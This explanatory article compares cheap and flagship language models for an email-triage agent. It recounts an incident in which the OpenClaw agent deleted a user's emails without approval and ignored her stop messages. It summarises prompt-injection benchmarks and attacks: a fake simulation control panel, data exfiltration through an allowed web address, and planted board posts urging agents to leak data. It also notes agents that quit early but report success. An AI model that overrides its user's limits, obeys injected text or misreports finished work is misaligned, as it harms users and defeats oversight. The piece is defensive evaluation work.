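The best-known accident with an email agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail and other services. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

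The agent began deleting emails. In screenshots that Willison describes, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

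Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces earlier text with a shorter version when the model's context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and it includes the conversation as well as every email the agent has read. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a photograph in a format that discards detail. Yue had given her instruction only in the conversation, and she said compaction had lost it, leaving the agent with the task of clearing out old mail but without the condition attached to it.

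This explanation is plausible, but nobody has independently confirmed it. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said yes and admitted breaking the rule. That answer seems inconsistent with the instruction having been lost, but her question had just restated the rule, and a model's account of its earlier behaviour is not a record of it. The agent may also have had a competing instruction. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a page in an unofficial archive of OpenClaw incidents, notes that no session logs, full transcript or developer's investigation are public.

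None of these accounts identifies the model, and it can't be inferred from the product's name because OpenClaw works with models from several developers. OpenClaw's release notes from August 2026, six months later, mention GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, which come from opposite ends of the price range. The incident is therefore not evidence that small models are more dangerous than large ones.

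The incident is better evidence about the software around the model. Yue's rule was text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing in her setup made the software refuse a deletion she hadn't approved. The stop messages may have failed for a similar reason. According to commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". Yue's messages contained other words, so the software may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation.

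A triage agent can avoid compaction by handling each email in a fresh session. The Nylas script does this, so the model receives the operator's instructions with every email. Compaction becomes a risk again when one session handles many emails. If each adds 600 tokens of text and output, a 200,000-token context window fills up after about 330 emails, which the example company receives in less than ten minutes.

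OpenClaw's agent responded by writing Yue's rule into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction. This keeps the rule in the model's context but doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. General note-taking may not help much either. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a notepad whose contents the software added to every prompt. On long tasks, the notepad improved no model's score and lowered six, apparently because taking and rereading notes used up steps and space. But the researchers measured how much of a task the models completed, not whether they remembered a prohibition.

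### Errors over several steps

Labelling an email takes one step, but resolving it may take five: find the customer, look up the order, check the refund policy, write a reply and file the message. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the chance of success is again *ρ*^*L*, where *ρ* is the reliability per step and *L* is the number of steps.

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 97% reliable per step | 95% reliable per step |
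|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 60% |

Suppose 1,000 of the company's emails a day need all five steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right fails on 49 emails, and one that gets 95% right fails on 226, so a gap of 4 percentage points on each step becomes a gap of nearly 18 on the whole task.

Khanal and colleagues measured how reliability falls in practice as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with the notepad and three times without it, completing 23,392 runs. Without the notepad, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The last column of the table covers document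 tasks that would take a person at least half an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Under 5 minutes | Over 2 hours | Long document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 25.3% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 53.5% | 8.1% | 30.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 73.7% | 55.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 74.7% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 92.9% | 79.8% | 93.9% |
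| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.9% | 79.8% | 83.8% |

The largest models did better at every task length, and the two smallest nearly always failed on long tasks. Size mattered less among mid-sized models, where Mistral Small did about as well as a Llama model with nearly three times as many parameters. The smallest models are also old. Llama 3.1, the privacy option in the Nylas recipe, dates from 2024.

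Document processing, which included converting files, merging records and extracting facts from reports, is the closest of the three fields to handling mail. With partial credit counted, average scores there barely changed with task length, from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest, while software engineering scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44. One likely reason is that a document job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. An agent's chance of failure depends more on the number of steps than on the time a person would take. A very small model may still fail most long document tasks, as Llama 3.1 did, completing only one in fourteen.

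Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than the *ρ*^*L* formula predicts, because a model that makes one mistake tends to stick with it. Their best example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a long task is treated as four short ones, the formula predicts that the model would pass 33% of tasks lasting 30 minutes to two hours, but it passed 22%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicted.

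The explanation is also flawed, because for a given error rate per step, clustered errors make an error-free run more likely. Similarly, GPT-4o's clustered failures on τ-bench left it with more perfect records than chance would predict. If some models do fall off faster, a simpler explanation is that long tasks contain harder steps. The formula is good enough for a rough estimate, but an operator can't use it to predict a particular model's performance on a long task from its results on short ones.

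### Success by level of difficulty

Factors other than the number of steps also make a task harder. Karmakar and Chatterjee divided their 30 tasks into six levels, each adding a new demand. All the tasks use made-up records, so a website failure or a changed database can't affect the result. The table shows the pass rates of three open models and GPT-5.

| What the task requires | Granite 4, 3 billion | Ministral 3, 8 billion | Gemma 4, 26 billion | GPT-5 |
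|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 84% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 80% | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 56% | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| Choosing a path based on a result | 16% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 4% | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Planning many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 16% | 0% | 10% |

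Sorting mail resembles the first level, and archiving or forwarding a message resembles the second. Issuing a refund that depends on the delivery date belongs to the fourth, where Granite's pass rate drops to 16% and GPT-5 fails about half the time. Replacing a small model with GPT-5 would not make an agent that handles these refunds reliable enough to work alone.

GPT-5 was clearly better than Gemma only at the hardest level. Karmakar and Chatterjee had 45 paired runs at each of the three middle levels, too few to tell whether the two models were equally good there.

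The models failed at the hardest level in different ways. GPT-5 mostly gave up too early or made a plan without carrying it out. Gemma ran out of permitted steps in 41% of runs and called tools that didn't exist in 36%. A triage agent's harness can reject a call to an invented tool and pass the email to a person, but it is harder to catch an agent that stops early and reports that it has finished.

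Size did not reliably predict performance, even within one family. The 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 passed 24% of one-call tasks, compared with 84% for the 8-billion version. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of one-call tasks but only 16% of those with two calls. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch in the format of its tool calls, which an operator would discover only by testing the model in the system where it will run.

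### Overwriting data by accident

Some mistakes are hard to undo. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. The testers place these where the model is likely to damage them. The July card gives one score for leaving the data intact and another for both leaving it intact and completing the task correctly, and higher scores are better.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
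|---|---|---|---|
| Data left intact | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Data left intact and task done correctly | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

This is the most direct evidence for the first premise, because it compares three tiers of the same generation from the same developer. If the scores are shares of runs, Luna damaged data in 27% of them and Sol in 17%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so an agent that archives email should do far less damage. Still, the flagship's score is too low to rely on the model alone to protect data. The newest large model is also not always the most careful, since the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for leaving data intact.

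OpenAI tested whether models operating a computer sought the user's confirmation when the rules required it, and Luna did as well as Sol. For financial transactions, Luna scored 1.00 and Sol 0.98. Both scored 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other cases. The rules were in the system message, which stayed in the model's context throughout. A small model may therefore request confirmation before sending an email as reliably as a large one, but still be worse at detecting that it is about to overwrite something.

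### Simple tasks on which small models keep up

The case for small models is strongest for single-step work. On tasks without tools, Gemma passed every run and beat GPT-5 by 20 points. All nine of GPT-5's failures there came from one task, summarising an incident. The scoring program looked for certain keywords, and GPT-5 had used other technical terms. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because smaller models passed the same task. A human grader might have been more lenient, so Gemma's lead probably doesn't reflect greater ability. It does suggest that a small model can follow a short, specific instruction at least as literally as a large one.

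On tasks with one tool call, Gemma and GPT-5 were statistically equivalent. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters were enough to pass 80% of tasks at each of these two levels with reasonable certainty. Training a small model on a single task can help further, as it did for the Antares models.

However, Karmakar and Chatterjee decided in advance to treat two models as equivalent if their pass rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, which is a loose standard for a busy inbox. At 50,000 emails a day, 10 points is 5,000 emails. If each error costs $2.50, the small model in the cost example stops being cheaper overall when its error rate is only about 0.3 points higher than the large model's.

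To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an error rate of 1.0% and one of 1.3%, an operator needs about 20,000 labelled emails for each model. The example company receives that many in ten hours, but people would have to check the labels. Testing both models on the same emails, and having people read only those on which the models disagree, would save most of that work.

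## Whether cheaper models are easier to hijack

A model that sorts legitimate mail well may still obey a malicious email, so the claim that small models are easier to hijack needs separate evidence. The tests that developers published in the summer of 2026 gave conflicting results. In one, attackers hijacked OpenAI's cheapest model more than twice as often as its flagship, but in another, the cheapest model was the most resistant to attack.

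### Why a small model might be weaker

To resist an indirect prompt injection, a model has to distinguish instructions in the email from the operator's instructions and give priority to the operator's. Developers train models to do this with examples in which the two conflict. They might spend less on this training for a cheap model than for their flagship.

A small model may also understand less of what it reads. Suppose an email about an invoice contains a request to forward last month's correspondence to a new address. Each phrase could appear in ordinary office mail, so the model has to infer that a supplier has no reason to make this request. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting has more opportunity to detect the mismatch, but operators who want fast, cheap labels often turn reasoning off.

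None of this follows from size alone. Finding good attacks to train on is expensive, but once a developer has them, it can use them for every model it sells. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI then used the system's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Limited ability can protect a model. An attack that needs four tool calls in the right order fails against a model that loses track after two. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is naturally harder to attack when it does less, but says this is not useful robustness.

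Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Anthropic attacked its large model Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning cut the share of successful attempts from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing tasks.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best evidence that cheaper models are easier to hijack comes from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers helped build the benchmark.

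The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. In each, the attacker wants the agent to do something irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment. Participants in a competition wrote the attacks, and the benchmark's builders kept 1,130 (about 40 per scenario) that worked well across different models. All the models had reasoning switched on. The table shows how often an attacker found at least one successful attack within 15 attempts.

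| Model | Position in its developer's range | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Large | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large, previous version | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Middle | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Middle | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Cheapest | 43.9% |

Among the OpenAI models, the cheaper ones have higher hijack rates, and Luna's is 2.2 times Sol's. Each of the 28 scenarios accounts for about 3.6 percentage points if all count equally. The gap between Sol and Terra therefore equals about three scenarios and could easily change with a different selection. The gap between Sol and Luna equals nearly seven, which is harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

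The differences between developers are larger still. Sonnet 5 is a mid-tier model, yet attackers succeeded against it less than a third as often as against Sol, OpenAI's flagship. An operator who chose Sol over Sonnet 5, expecting a flagship to be safer, would have made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic did not include a Haiku model in the comparison, so the results don't cover its cheapest tier.

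Anthropic has an obvious interest in a table that ranks its newest model first, but the test conditions probably favoured its competitors. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, some of which may have had safeguards. OpenAI has since published a worse figure for Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against the new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. These two figures make Anthropic's result for Sol more credible, but they can't confirm the order of Sol, Terra and Luna.

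### How success adds up over repeated attempts

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%

of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, about half of that.

The main reason is probably that the scenarios are not equally hard. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, the benchmark reports the average over all scenarios of

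1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

This quantity rises quickly at first and then levels off, because an attacker who has already succeeded gains nothing from further successes. When successes are concentrated in a few scenarios, many of them are redundant, so the average is lower than the simple formula predicts.

For example, suppose every attempt to hijack Sol fails in 78% of scenarios, and 14% of attempts succeed in the other 22%. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once in 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 19.7% of all scenarios. The real distribution is certainly more complicated, but this one reproduces both published figures almost exactly.

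Results for an older model follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, which measured the success rate of very strong attacks over 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the simple formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
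| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts against Opus 4.5 but badly wrong for a hundred, because by then the attackers have exhausted the easy cases and are mostly retrying cases where the model resists the attack.

The example company runs one agent, with one prompt and one set of tools, so it resembles a single scenario more than the average of 28. If its agent is among the vulnerable 22%, an attacker who sends 15 different emails succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise, the same emails achieve nothing. The published 20% describes neither case, and the company can find out which one applies only by testing its own agent.

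### OpenAI's tests of the same three models

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added a test to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-Red wrote the attacks and controlled a single message in each scenario, such as the text returned by a tool. An attack succeeded if the model did something outside the user's original request. OpenAI calculated the share of attempts that succeeded.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates for indirect injection of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's September card supports the figure for Sol, since it gives the previous model's resistance to the same kind of attack as 96.23%, which implies a 3.77% success rate.

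The July card also includes two older tests that use fixed collections of known attacks. One covers connectors, which link a model to outside services, and the other covers search and function calling, OpenAI's term for tool calls. The table shows OpenAI's scores as attack success rates, which assumes that a score is the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
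| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Known attacks on search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Known attacks on connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Luna did worst in three rows and best in one. Terra, the middle tier, resisted the search and function-calling attacks better than the other two. The connector attacks hardly worked on any of the three, so that row is no basis for ranking them.

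The first two rows disagree partly because one gives the chance of success within 15 attempts and the other gives the success rate per attempt. Measured per attempt, the two tests nearly agree for Sol, at 3.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark and 3.77% against GPT-Red. They agree less closely for Luna, at 2.94% per attempt against GPT-Red and probably at least 3.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark. The 3.8% is the lowest average consistent with Luna's 43.9% rate within 15 attempts if repeated attempts within a scenario are independent, and the average would be higher if successes are concentrated in some scenarios, as they seem to be for Sol.

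The attacks probably explain more. In OpenAI's copy of a public attack competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the August test measures resistance to methods the models had been trained to resist. People wrote the attacks in the Gray Swan set. A small model that had learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, but not the general rule about whose instructions to follow, would do well on OpenAI's test and badly on Gray Swan's. That would fit Luna's results, though it is only a guess.

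Luna may also have failed some of the tasks that GPT-Red set for it, and a failed task counts as a defence. The three rates lie within 0.83 percentage points of each other, so a somewhat different mix of scenarios might have changed their order.

OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the ranking, because the company sells all three models and has little reason to make its flagship look worst. But it does benefit from low rates overall, and it chose the scenarios, built the attacker and trained the defenders. For an operator deciding between Luna and Sol, the Gray Swan result deserves more weight because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. The August result is still good evidence that a cheaper model isn't necessarily weaker against every kind of attack.

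### Newer models against older ones

A model's age can matter more than its tier. In OpenAI's test of known attacks on search and function calling, the newer, cheaper Luna resisted 89.7%, while GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 69.7% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 56.8%. An operator who had kept one of the older models for safety would have done better to switch to Luna, at least against these attacks.

By September, OpenAI had dropped both of its older tests because recent models scored too well on them to be told apart. On the harder GPT-Red test, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, one fourteenth of the rate against Luna in August. Astra is both newer and far more expensive than Luna, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of price.

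OpenAI also compared GPT-6 models directly by giving them a browsing task and planting a message board in the browser's stored data. Messages on the board, apparently from other AI agents, encouraged improper actions such as disclosing private information. Among the runs in which a model found the board, GPT-6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 11% and GPT-6 Luna in none. GPT-6 Astra also never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 52%.

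The new Luna did better than the new Sol and much better than the previous flagship. The test differs from an email attack because the models had to go to the board and read it. Luna found the board in only 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others, so it may have been safer partly because it explored less. A triage agent doesn't have that protection, because its harness shows it every email.

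### Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's tests of its middle and large tiers give mixed results too. Three used attackers who could refine their attacks, which Anthropic considers more informative than using fixed sets of attacks. In the browser test, professional testers attacked models in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic had not trained on these environments and chose them so that the model would always see the attack. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario.

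The table gives results with reasoning on and no additional safeguards. The figures in brackets are the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Browser, per attempt | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) |
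| Computer use, per attempt | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |

The cheaper Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in two tests and worse in two. In the browser test, attackers succeeded at least once in 7.0% of environments with Sonnet 5 and 8.5% with Opus 5. The gap was much wider per attempt, where the success rate against Sonnet 5 was a quarter of the rate against Opus 5. Those rates correspond to about 12 successful attempts against Sonnet 5, little more than one per compromised environment, and about 48 against Opus 5, more than four per compromised environment.

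An attacker who needed only one success in ten emails would therefore have found Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 almost equally hard to hijack. But attacks that worked at all worked more reliably on Opus 5, so an attacker who wanted to repeat one every day would have preferred it. Sonnet 5's advantage was clearer with reasoning off, when attacks succeeded in 7 environments, compared with 15 for Opus 5.

The models' ranking can also change a lot from one test to another. Claude Mythos 5, from a separate line of Anthropic models, was almost as robust as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts, but in the browser test 29.7% of single attempts against it succeeded.

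The results also depend on how the attackers prepared. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's software optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it developed them on an earlier set of models and then used them on the new ones. This gives new models an advantage, because nobody has yet searched for their particular weaknesses. Anthropic points out that its attackers could practise on the exact scenarios and were not blocked after repeated failures, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

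Additional safeguards made a larger difference in the browser than the choice of model. Anthropic repeated the test with software that inspects incoming content for injected instructions and blocks dangerous tool calls. With this software, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one environment, down from 81 without it.

### A public competition with 13 models

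Most of these tests leave out the cheapest tier or come from a developer with models to sell. A public competition offers a broader comparison, although its models are older. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attempts spanned 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and computer use. The reported rates exclude four scenarios that came from a trial round.

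Each participant saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to provoke. They wrote the text of one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave the user a reply that hid it. Participants could watch how a model responded and revise their text before submitting it. The competition replaced the models' names with random labels so that participants couldn't pick out the ones they expected to be weak.

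Dziemian and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing successful attacks by all attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship in its time, did worst with 8.5%. Anthropic's three tiers were at the other end, in order of price:

| Model | Attack success per attempt | Emails for an even chance, by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 |
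| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 |

This is weak evidence that cheaper models are easier to hijack. Haiku's rate is 2.6 times that of Opus, but both rates are low, and even 139 emails are few at the example company's volume. Haiku was also far more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more prestigious model.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two Claude models ran with it off. The real gap between the tiers is wider than the table suggests if reasoning helps Haiku resist attacks, and narrower if it hurts. One result from the competition suggests that reasoning helps. When the researchers later tried a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.8 suggest the opposite.

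The requirement to hide the attack also makes Haiku look worse than it would in an unattended inbox. Of the attacks that made the model perform the harmful action, 41.9% also passed the check on its reply for Haiku, 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Haiku performed the action in about 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. These are rough estimates, since nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks. But they suggest that much of Opus's advantage came from replies that let the user notice something had gone wrong, which helps little if nobody reads them.

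Dziemian and colleagues also compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that they used to measure general capability. More capable models were slightly more robust, with a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if capability and robustness were unrelated (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

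The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, though they say more capable models within a family may be more robust, as was the case for Claude. The competition tested 13 models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between capability and robustness, and a score on science questions isn't the same as size or price. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence alone lets a model see through attacks.

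### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker usually doesn't know which model reads a company's mail. To find out how much this matters, Dziemian and colleagues tested every model against 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition.

An attack that defeats a strong model will probably work on a weak one, but the reverse is rarely true. The 44 attacks in this collection that had defeated Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

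A robust model therefore gives some protection against people who reuse simple attacks found elsewhere. It gives much less against someone who has developed an attack on a robust model, and a weaker model is exposed to both kinds of attacker. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

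These results also explain why published rates for a single model vary so much. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts during the competition, which counted every failed experiment. The rate was 2.5% for attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% on the benchmark of very strong attacks that The Decoder describes. This ninefold difference is larger than the difference between Haiku and Opus in the competition, so rates from two tests can't show which of two models is safer unless the tests used the same attacks.

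Some attacks work on both cheap and expensive models. VentureBeat describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. A file with hidden instructions made the agent send private data to an outside account through an Anthropic web address that the software allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model.

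### Testing the model that will read the mail

Robustness also varies within the cheapest tier. Fabraix, a vendor, compared how much an attacker would have to spend to break each of six budget models. In this early result, the strongest model cost about twenty times as much to break as the weakest. If every attempt costs about the same, attack success rates also differ roughly twentyfold, compared with 2.2-fold between Luna and Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. Other tests may not reproduce one vendor's figures, but an operator could gain more robustness by comparing several small models than by moving up a tier without checking.

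Even a model's full name may not identify what was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, explains that ChatGPT had received new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still used the July versions. OpenAI also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so the results describe different behaviour from tests with extended reasoning. Fine-tuning and compression can also change a model's resistance to hijacking.

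An operator should therefore test the exact model version, with the reasoning setting, prompt and tools that the agent will use. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 3 ÷ *n* of the time. That limit is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. At the example company's token counts and prices, 3,000 test emails would cost about $1.30 with Luna and $24 with the illustrative large model.

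Writing attacks that differ enough from one another takes the most effort. Testers should also revise the attacks after seeing how the agent responds, because a set that defeated last year's models may fail entirely against the current one.

Willison describes a test, close to the conditions of a real inbox, in which people made about 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's prompt forbade it to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, and no attempt succeeded. With no successes in that many attempts, the success rate of attempts like these was probably below 0.05%. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one large model protecting one secret, and a small model might have done as well or much worse. Willison still advises against systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

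The example company would learn more by running the same attacks against Luna, Haiku 5.5 and a large model in its own harness than by comparing their tiers. If a small model is hijacked no more often than the large one, its low price is no reason to reject it. The company would need to repeat the test whenever the provider releases a new version under the same name.

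## Fine-tuned, compressed and self-hosted small models

When a company runs an open model on its own machines, a provider can't replace the model under the same name. But the company often alters the model to suit the job or the hardware, and the developer's safety tests don't cover the altered version.

Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken two trained behaviours: refusing harmful requests from the user, and ignoring instructions from someone other than the user. The second matters more for a model that triages an inbox. Most experiments on altered models measure refusal, so they are only indirect evidence of how easily an outsider's instructions can hijack a model.

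### Fine-tuning on the company's own mail

For the example company, fine-tuning would mean adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, using past emails and their correct labels. These examples contain no harmful requests to refuse, and the adjustments that improve sorting can also make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

Researchers knew of this problem before 2025. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes early experiments in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough for attacks to succeed more than 90% of the time on safety tests, while the models kept their general abilities. A company's mail is unlikely to contain such examples, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmless general-purpose data also removed part of the safety training. Business mail often contains the formats that tended to do the most harm in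 that study: lists, bullet points and mathematical formats.

*GradShield* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 100 examples from harmless datasets can push a model towards harmful behaviour. The researchers deliberately chose unusual examples, so a random sample of company mail would probably do less harm. *GradShield* also warns that measured safety depends heavily on minor choices in the test, so applying one study's figure to another model is risky.

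Fine-tuning could make a model more or less resistant to prompt injection. A model trained to label thousands of emails containing requests may get better at treating requests as data. It may also lose some of what the developer taught it about whose instructions to follow.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Open models usually come with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

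*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One test used jailbreak prompts, and another gave the model the first few words of a harmful answer to continue. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with unsafe and deceptive requests. The table shows how often each model complied, so lower figures are safer.

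| Model and test | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmful answer already begun | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, unsafe requests | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, deceptive requests | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe requests | 56.7% | 77.6% |

The Llama copy went along with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. The increase for Qwen3-4B on unsafe requests was 13 of 300 prompts, which could be chance. The 1.7-billion-parameter copy was broken. The share of its answers that were incoherent rose from 3% to 42%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. An operator would notice this damage as soon as the model started sorting mail.

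*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports ten cases in which a compressed model kept acceptable quality but refused much less often, a change that a quality check alone would miss. The effect also depends on the compression method. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), four methods changed the share of safe answers from Gemma-7B by less than one percentage point, while a fifth made nearly all its answers unusable.

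To find the cause, Kaya added random errors of the same size to the weights. These had almost no effect on average, so the changes came from the particular rounding errors, not from a general loss of precision. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M, from the program llama.cpp, changed neither the Llama model nor Qwen2.5. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026), in which other formats shifted refusal by up to 57 points but no Q4_K_M copy shifted it by more than 3. Q4_K_M is therefore a reasonable first choice, though Kaya advises comparing every copy with its original.

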